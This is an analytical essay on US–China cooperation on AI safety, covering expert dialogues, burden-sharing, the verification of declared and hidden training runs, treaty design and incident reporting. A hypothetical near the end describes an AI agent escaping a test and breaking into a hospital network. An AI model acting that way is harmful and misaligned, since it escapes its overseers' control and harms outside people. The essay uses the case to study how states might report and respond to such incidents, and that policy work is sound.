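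Americans seem to want both AI safety and a lead over other countries. In a survey of about 3,000 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Almost as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A rule that also bound China might satisfy both wishes, but neither question included that option. A better survey would ask people in the United States and China whether they would support a limit on both countries if inspectors from each could visit the other's data centres, though respondents in China may be wary of contradicting the government.

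### The people who accept invitations

The organisers of a dialogue choose whom to invite, and people who think cooperation is hopeless have little reason to come. If only one expert in ten favoured cooperation, an organiser who knew 300 experts could still fill a meeting of 30 with supporters. Their unanimous statement would not show what the other 270 thought.

This circle is small. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, 21 had signed an earlier one. The 14-member Singapore steering committee includes all four founders of the dialogues and four other signatories of the first four statements. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the other three founders advise on it. Yao and Xue Lan, who has signed several of the statements, also help lead the Chinese association.

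The Singapore meetings suffer less from this problem because many of their contributors are company researchers with no public record of campaigning for cooperation. Employers may have sent some of them to monitor the discussion. Their agreement is more informative than another statement from the founders would be, although it concerns less contentious matters.

Including more scientists doesn't remove the bias. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models and to keep a register of serious security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign and has attributed recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Nobody knows how many scientists saw the letter and agreed with him. Scientists within the same country evidently disagree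 about AI risk too, so a meeting can be politically diverse and still leave out the sceptics.

Chinese policymakers may also worry about different things from the scientists who represent China abroad. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest than about a threat to humanity. According to him, Chinese companies think rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off. MIRI, however, quotes Xi's July 2026 call for measures to "forestall loss of control". Both accounts are selective, since MIRI set out to collect promising statements and Chan set out to explain a difference. The regulations Chan describes are probably better evidence of Beijing's current priorities than a conference speech, though Xi's words make it easier for officials to take up the issue of loss of control.

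Organisers can reply that a useful group needs to find workable ideas and have members whom governments listen to, but need not be representative. Chatham House points to the IPCC as a scientist-led body whose findings governments use, but warns that policymakers can co-opt independent experts or blame them.

The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, are a closer precedent. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet government then offered to accept three stations on its territory and two or three inspections a year. The US government wanted more inspections, and in 1963 the governments settled for a ban that left underground tests legal and needed no inspectors. The scientists had brought the two sides closer on a technical question but could not resolve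 how much intrusion each government would tolerate. Pugwash is also famous because governments adopted some of its ideas, and most private dialogues have had much less influence.

### Agreeing on the danger but not on the bill

Suppose the United States and China both accept that a certain kind of AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each would lose 100, and that a limit on training would remove this risk. The limit is worth 10 to each country. The leading country would lose 12 by giving up part of its lead, while the other would lose only 3. Their combined net gain would be 5, but the leader would have a net loss of 2 and will refuse unless the other gives it at least that much in money or other concessions.

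Real disagreements over how to share the burden would be harder to settle, because the two sides would also dispute the size of each share. A rule against publishing powerful models would fall mainly on Chinese companies that rely on open release. A slowdown would make American companies lose part of their lead, but Chan notes that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap, so they might see a slowdown as a way of keeping them behind. Governments have argued over how to share the burden of addressing climate change for decades after accepting the basic science. The IDAIS signatories have said that developers should have to prove their systems safe, but not how the United States and China should share the burden of a limit on both.

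## Studies of what rivals can share, verify and promise

Two governments that fear the same accident still have to decide what they can safely tell each other, how to check each other's claims, and what terms to commit to. Engineers and policy researchers have published detailed proposals for all three. No AI treaty has used them yet, so researchers can argue that a design is feasible but have no record of how it performs.

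### Research that gives little away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what a country risks by working on AI safety with a rival. The joint work might make the world's most capable AI more powerful, or help the rival more than the country itself. It might expose secrets, such as weak points in the national computer networks that researchers want to protect from AI-enabled attacks. It might let the rival do harm directly, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper assessed four areas of research against these risks.

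| Area | Help to a rival's AI | Secrets at risk | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Small, if limited to facts both sides know | Chip designs, data-centre security | Backdoors that let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols and standards | Minimal | Few, outside national security | States may favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | General tools also speed up ordinary development | Details of national computing systems | Misuse of shared computers, tampering |
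| Evaluations | Ways to draw out a model's best performance | Knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons | Access to the models under test |

They judged verification methods and protocols easier to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. People who write a protocol mostly write down what they all already know. Evaluators' methods for drawing out a model's abilities, by contrast, can help a rival improve its own models. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly raised its performance on many tasks.

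Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still cooperate on less sensitive evaluations, such as tests for false or biased content. That would protect secrets, but the United States and China are unlikely to agree on tests of content. They could more plausibly agree on tests for biological weapons, which are among the most secret.

The favourable rating for verification covers research on methods. Using the methods is riskier, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how the owner guards the site. To deal with backdoors in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

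In the early 1960s the United States gave its adversary, the Soviet Union, the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States benefited from sharing them because a Soviet accident could have hurt it too. A reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself might also be safe and useful to share with a rival.

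These ratings are unscored judgments by 22 people, none of whom listed a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might rank the risks differently. Many verification schemes would require governments to reveal how many advanced chips their companies have, and Beijing may be especially reluctant to do so given American export controls.

### Checking a declared training run

Suppose two governments agree to require developers to test, before release, whether any model trained with more than a set amount of computing helps people make biological weapons. Each developer would declare its large training runs, including the chips, data and code used. A state could cheat by letting a developer make a false declaration or by hiding a run.

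*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate checks for declared and undeclared training runs. For declared runs, inspectors confirm that the model came from the run described and that its test results are genuine. To detect undeclared runs, they check that known data centres have no unexplained computing and that nobody is hiding other data centres. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not affect ordinary users.

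*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines some of those ratings with the assessments by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses chips that developers own |
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | Usable now, but not continuous |
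| Power records | That a large computing site exists | Usable now for rough detection |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Needs little preparation, effectiveness unclear |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Replaying parts of a training run | That the declared run produced the model | Needs research |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | What the chips were doing | Needs research and new hardware |
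| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Up to 4 years to develop, 4 more to spread |
| Joint cryptographic approval of each run | That all parties consented | No prototype |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. They may also arrive late. Governments can impose special hardware fairly easily as long as a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari expects that concentration to decline over roughly the time engineers would need to finish developing the mechanisms.

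A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places narrow the area. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and site visits as established but invasive. It suggests that export-control officials could try out such methods before any treaty needs them. That seems sensible, although Beijing might distrust a tool that Washington first used to enforce restrictions on China.

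To make a training run replayable, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector can then check the run without repeating all of it, by redoing the training for a random sample of the segments between saved copies and comparing the results with those copies. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments, checking 20 finds at least one false segment about 64% of the time, and checking 60 does so about 95% of the time. But a developer might design data or code to pass the replay, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect that.

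Until engineers solve such problems, governments would have to rely heavily on people. If whistleblowers, interviews and foreign intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project, the project would have a 66% chance of exposure. The chances may not be independent, because a government that picks only loyal staff and isolates them weakens all three methods at once. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of all three unclear.

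### Protecting secrets and answering an alarm

A developer won't hand its model to a foreign inspector, so the checks have to produce a result without revealing the evidence. One option is a small computing cluster that both governments have examined and guard together. The developer loads its records there, the inspector's program replays chosen segments of them, and only the result leaves the cluster.

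Both sides must then trust the processors in that cluster, which is hard when one side's companies designed them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of a cluster's activity without relying on processors that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from this evidence whether the developer had complied.

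Negotiators can also limit what an inspector's equipment can record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI treaty could similarly allow a power meter that records whether a cluster is running but is too coarse to reveal more about its work.

When a check finds a discrepancy, the most likely explanation is often innocent. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the operators were cooperating. Suppose inspectors used a tool that flags 95% of clusters that break the rules and wrongly flags 5% of those that comply. If 2 of 1,000 clusters were breaking the rules, the tool would flag about 52, of which about 50 would be innocent. A treaty that punished every flag would therefore punish mostly compliant operators and would probably soon collapse.

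The response should therefore begin with a request for an explanation, followed by a replay and then a visit. A guilty state might refuse at any stage. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat refusal itself as a breach, and that nuclear inspectors already presume that refusal is a sign of a breach.

Some engineers propose building the penalty into the chip. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. But few governments would run their economy on chips that a foreign government could switch off. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that power, but a state that distrusts all of them would still prefer to make its own chips.

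### Hidden data centres

Inspectors can replay only the training runs they know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on declared chips can't rule out forbidden research in a secret data centre. The checks would at least prevent the results of that research from being used on the largest known clusters.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how small a data centre must be to avoid detection. It measured size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. An automated search of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed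 all four below that.

Whether this is good enough depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires. Four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three such limits if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| H100s in the cluster | Can others find it? | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
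|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Probably | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless disguised | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Often not | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations looks enforceable for now, because a violator would need a site too large to hide easily, but a limit of 10²⁴ does not, because a thousand chips could pass it in a month. The higher limit would not last if developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, because a task that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in ten years.

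*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI development. The coalition would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Clusters near that threshold are hundreds of times too small for satellites to find, so the plan depends on states declaring their chips and moving them to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

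Governments could also monitor chip factories. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory these chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. That search would be hard. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might still be unaccounted for after further tracing, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000.

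They assume that each state's own controls work and do not ask how Washington and Beijing would check each other. The figure of 10,000 chips also rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do much better. A government deciding whether to sign would need to know how much better, but the agencies would be reluctant to tell a rival.

The case for verification also depends on cooperation being necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that it may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very good security around its models. An American official who believes the United States can do this will see little reason to let Chinese inspectors in.

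### A core of sixteen

Velasco and colleagues suggested criteria for joining the core track of their reformed AI summits, including a country's AI capability, its legal authority over leading developers, its expert talent and its regulation. They named sixteen possible members: the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the EU, and five of its member states (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). The core would control the agenda on advanced AI and choose each summit's host two years ahead. Three successive hosts would plan together.

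The plan brings in both main rivals without a values test, and sixteen members can negotiate more easily than ninety. The leading companies would take part as well, with observer status if the states wanted to keep membership for themselves. (Two of the 30 people who signed the proposal worked at Google DeepMind, which would be an obvious candidate.)

The list includes no African or Latin American country. Velasco and colleagues want hosting to rotate among regions, with core members in each region bidding for it, so with this list, neither region would ever host. They admit that critics may call a selective core elitist. The criteria make that charge harder to answer, because the Netherlands and Spain could qualify through talent or regulation without having a leading developer, and Brazil would surely ask why it could not.

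*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes the opposite, a system centred on the UN, on the grounds that no country can escape the effects of AI. Founders who prefer a small core could partly answer this objection by giving outsiders some rights that the core can't vote away. A country in the broader track might have the right to be warned promptly of any incident that affects it, and to join the core once it meets published criteria. It would still have less say than core members when the core decided how much risk to accept on everyone's behalf.

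### Certificates for whole countries

As another way to reach outsiders, Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies. A country would earn certification by adopting and enforcing common safety standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

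The threat of losing sales to certified countries gives a reluctant government a reason to join even if it cares little about safety. For example, a country's developers might earn $10 billion a year from AI and have to pay $1 billion to meet the standards. If 20% of their sales go to certified countries, staying out costs them $2 billion, so the government should join. It should refuse if the share is only 5%, because staying out then costs $500 million. The pressure therefore works best on medium-sized exporters. It is much weaker on the United States and China, whose companies have huge markets at home.

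A poorer country might reasonably call this coercion, because large importers would write the rules and everyone else would have to obey them to keep trading. The importers could also use safety as an excuse to shut out foreign competitors. To reduce these dangers, the body could apply the same test to its founders, send inspectors from several regions, publish its reasons and hear appeals. These safeguards would be most credible if the body had already refused a certificate to a powerful founder, but it is hard to imagine the body doing so.

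Certifying countries means a careful developer loses its export market if its government fails the test. That may be deliberate, since the developer would then lobby for better regulation. But in a country where companies have little influence over the government, the developer would be punished for something it could not change.

### Access by tier and promises with conditions

Adan and colleagues would restrict some information even among full members of the evaluators' network. For example, methods for testing national security risks might go only to governments that already exchange intelligence.

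China would not be in that group, although it has some of the models that most need such tests. A state in a lower tier also can't see the knowledge withheld from it, so it can't judge whether that knowledge is dangerous or merely useful. One remedy is to make access depend partly on need, so that a government under attack gets the information required to defend itself, whatever its tier.

Governments that fear binding themselves alone could make a commitment take effect only once named rivals have joined. For example, the United States and China could both ratify a limit on training, and neither would have to obey it until the other had ratified it too. In the Amsterdam experiment, most groups of three volunteers refused to bind themselves while a fourth player stayed free. A condition like this removes the fear of being bound while a rival is not.

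If a treaty can take effect only after certain named states join, each of them has a veto, which is one reason the nuclear test ban is still not in force. Requiring a share of the world's frontier computing instead may not help. If a treaty began once its members had 80% of that computing, and the United States had 60% and China 25%, either could still block it by staying out. Developers might also hurry to finish their largest training runs before the treaty's limit took effect.

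Negotiators could limit the damage by attaching the condition only to promises that would put a country at a disadvantage if it kept them alone. A duty to warn others of an incident could begin at once, since a country doesn't lose its lead by giving a warning first. The limit on training would take effect only when the rival joined. In Gilligan's model, bargaining over different duties for different members can also raise total effort, but here the duties would differ only until the rival joined.

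### Votes, suspension and exit

Members could keep a treaty's tests up to date by letting a technical committee change them with a two-thirds vote and requiring consensus only for new duties. The Montreal Protocol similarly lets its parties vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, but each party must separately accept the addition of a new chemical.

A seemingly minor technical change can shift the burden from one country to another. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, for example, might bring a rival's entire industry under inspection. A state could have 60 days to send such a decision back to the full membership. Each state's appeals would need a limit, perhaps two a year, because unlimited appeals would in effect restore the veto.

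Suspending a member needs similar care. When the members of the Helsinki process suspended Yugoslavia, Yugoslavia sent their observers home, and they could no longer monitor Kosovo. An AI body could instead take away a violator's vote and its access to shared research, while continuing to inspect its data centres and exchange urgent warnings with it. The accused state should not vote on its own case. However, the United States or China might not care about losing a vote, and could expel the inspectors even if the rules forbade it.

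A state that wants to leave should have to give notice and accept inspections until the notice period ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. On the figures above, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about ten months to reach 10²⁷ operations, so a ten-month notice period would give the other parties time to prepare before the departing state could finish such a run. No rule can force a government in a hurry to wait that long, but if it expelled the inspectors early, the other parties would infer that it was probably planning such a run.

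### A dangerous incident in one state

The following hypothetical case illustrates how these rules might work together. A developer in State A discovers that an AI agent has escaped from a test and broken into outside computers, including a hospital network in State B. States A and B are rivals, and both belong to the same AI safety body, as does State C, which the agent has not affected. The deadlines below are invented, because no AI treaty has yet set any.

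| Time after discovery | Who tells whom | What they must say | What they may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Developer to State A | What happened, what it reached, whether it is continuing | Nothing relevant |
| 24 hours | State A to State B | Which systems the agent entered, signs of intrusion, how to stop it | The developer's name, the model's design |
| 7 days | State A to all members | Type of incident, severity, whether it is over | Victims' names, methods others could copy |
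| 60 days | State A to all members | Cause and corrections | Trade secrets, classified material |

The developer's duty would have to come from State A's own law, and the United States has no federal law that specifically requires such reports. The other duties resemble the notice of military exercises agreed at Helsinki, since State A must give a warning but doesn't need permission. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 has no published deadlines.

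Members would also have to define an incident. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries cooperate on this, because a shared definition would let them combine their records. A broad definition would produce more reports than the system could handle. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, an OECD monitor documented more than 7,900 AI incidents and risks in 2024, or about 22 a day. A narrow definition could cover an agent that breaks into foreign computers, the theft of a highly capable model, and a developer's loss of control over a running copy of a model.

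The hardest choice is how much to say about the break-in. State B's hospital can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, but State B's intelligence service could use the same flaw against State A. State A might first tell the company that makes the faulty software, then tell State B when a fix is ready or after three days, whichever comes first. That leaves the hospital exposed for up to three days. State C, which has to wait a week for any news, would object strongly if it used the same software, so State A should warn every member likely to have the flaw.

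Some notices will be wrong. A developer with four hours to report may mistake a human hacker for its own agent, and State A should be able to correct the notice without penalty. A deliberate lie is more serious. State A might describe a government cyberattack as an accident, or invent an incident hoping that State B will shut down similar systems. Members could ask three experts, one from each side and one from a country both accept, to examine the records on a computer that State A controls.

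If State A says nothing, State B may still notice the intrusion and trace it back. State B would then send a question, and State A would have 24 hours to answer. If the answer didn't match the evidence, the expert team would have a week to investigate. The team would also have to examine State B's evidence, which might be mistaken or forged. If State A refused to let the team in, the others would treat the refusal as a breach and suspend its access to shared research, but they would keep sending it urgent warnings.

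A government that can hide an incident will weigh the harm from admitting it against the risk of being caught. Suppose an honest report would do State A 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost business. If State A has a 20% chance of being caught after staying silent, the penalty must exceed 50 units to make honesty the better choice. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of just over 20 units is enough. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, which rivals are more likely to accept.

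Members could also encourage honest reporting by keeping early notices confidential and promising not to punish a state for an accident it reports on time. This would conflict with jurisdictional certification. If State A could lose its certificate, and therefore its export markets, over a serious accident, it would have a strong reason not to report it. The certifying body would have to judge a country by how it supervises its developers and responds to accidents, rather than by how many accidents it reports.
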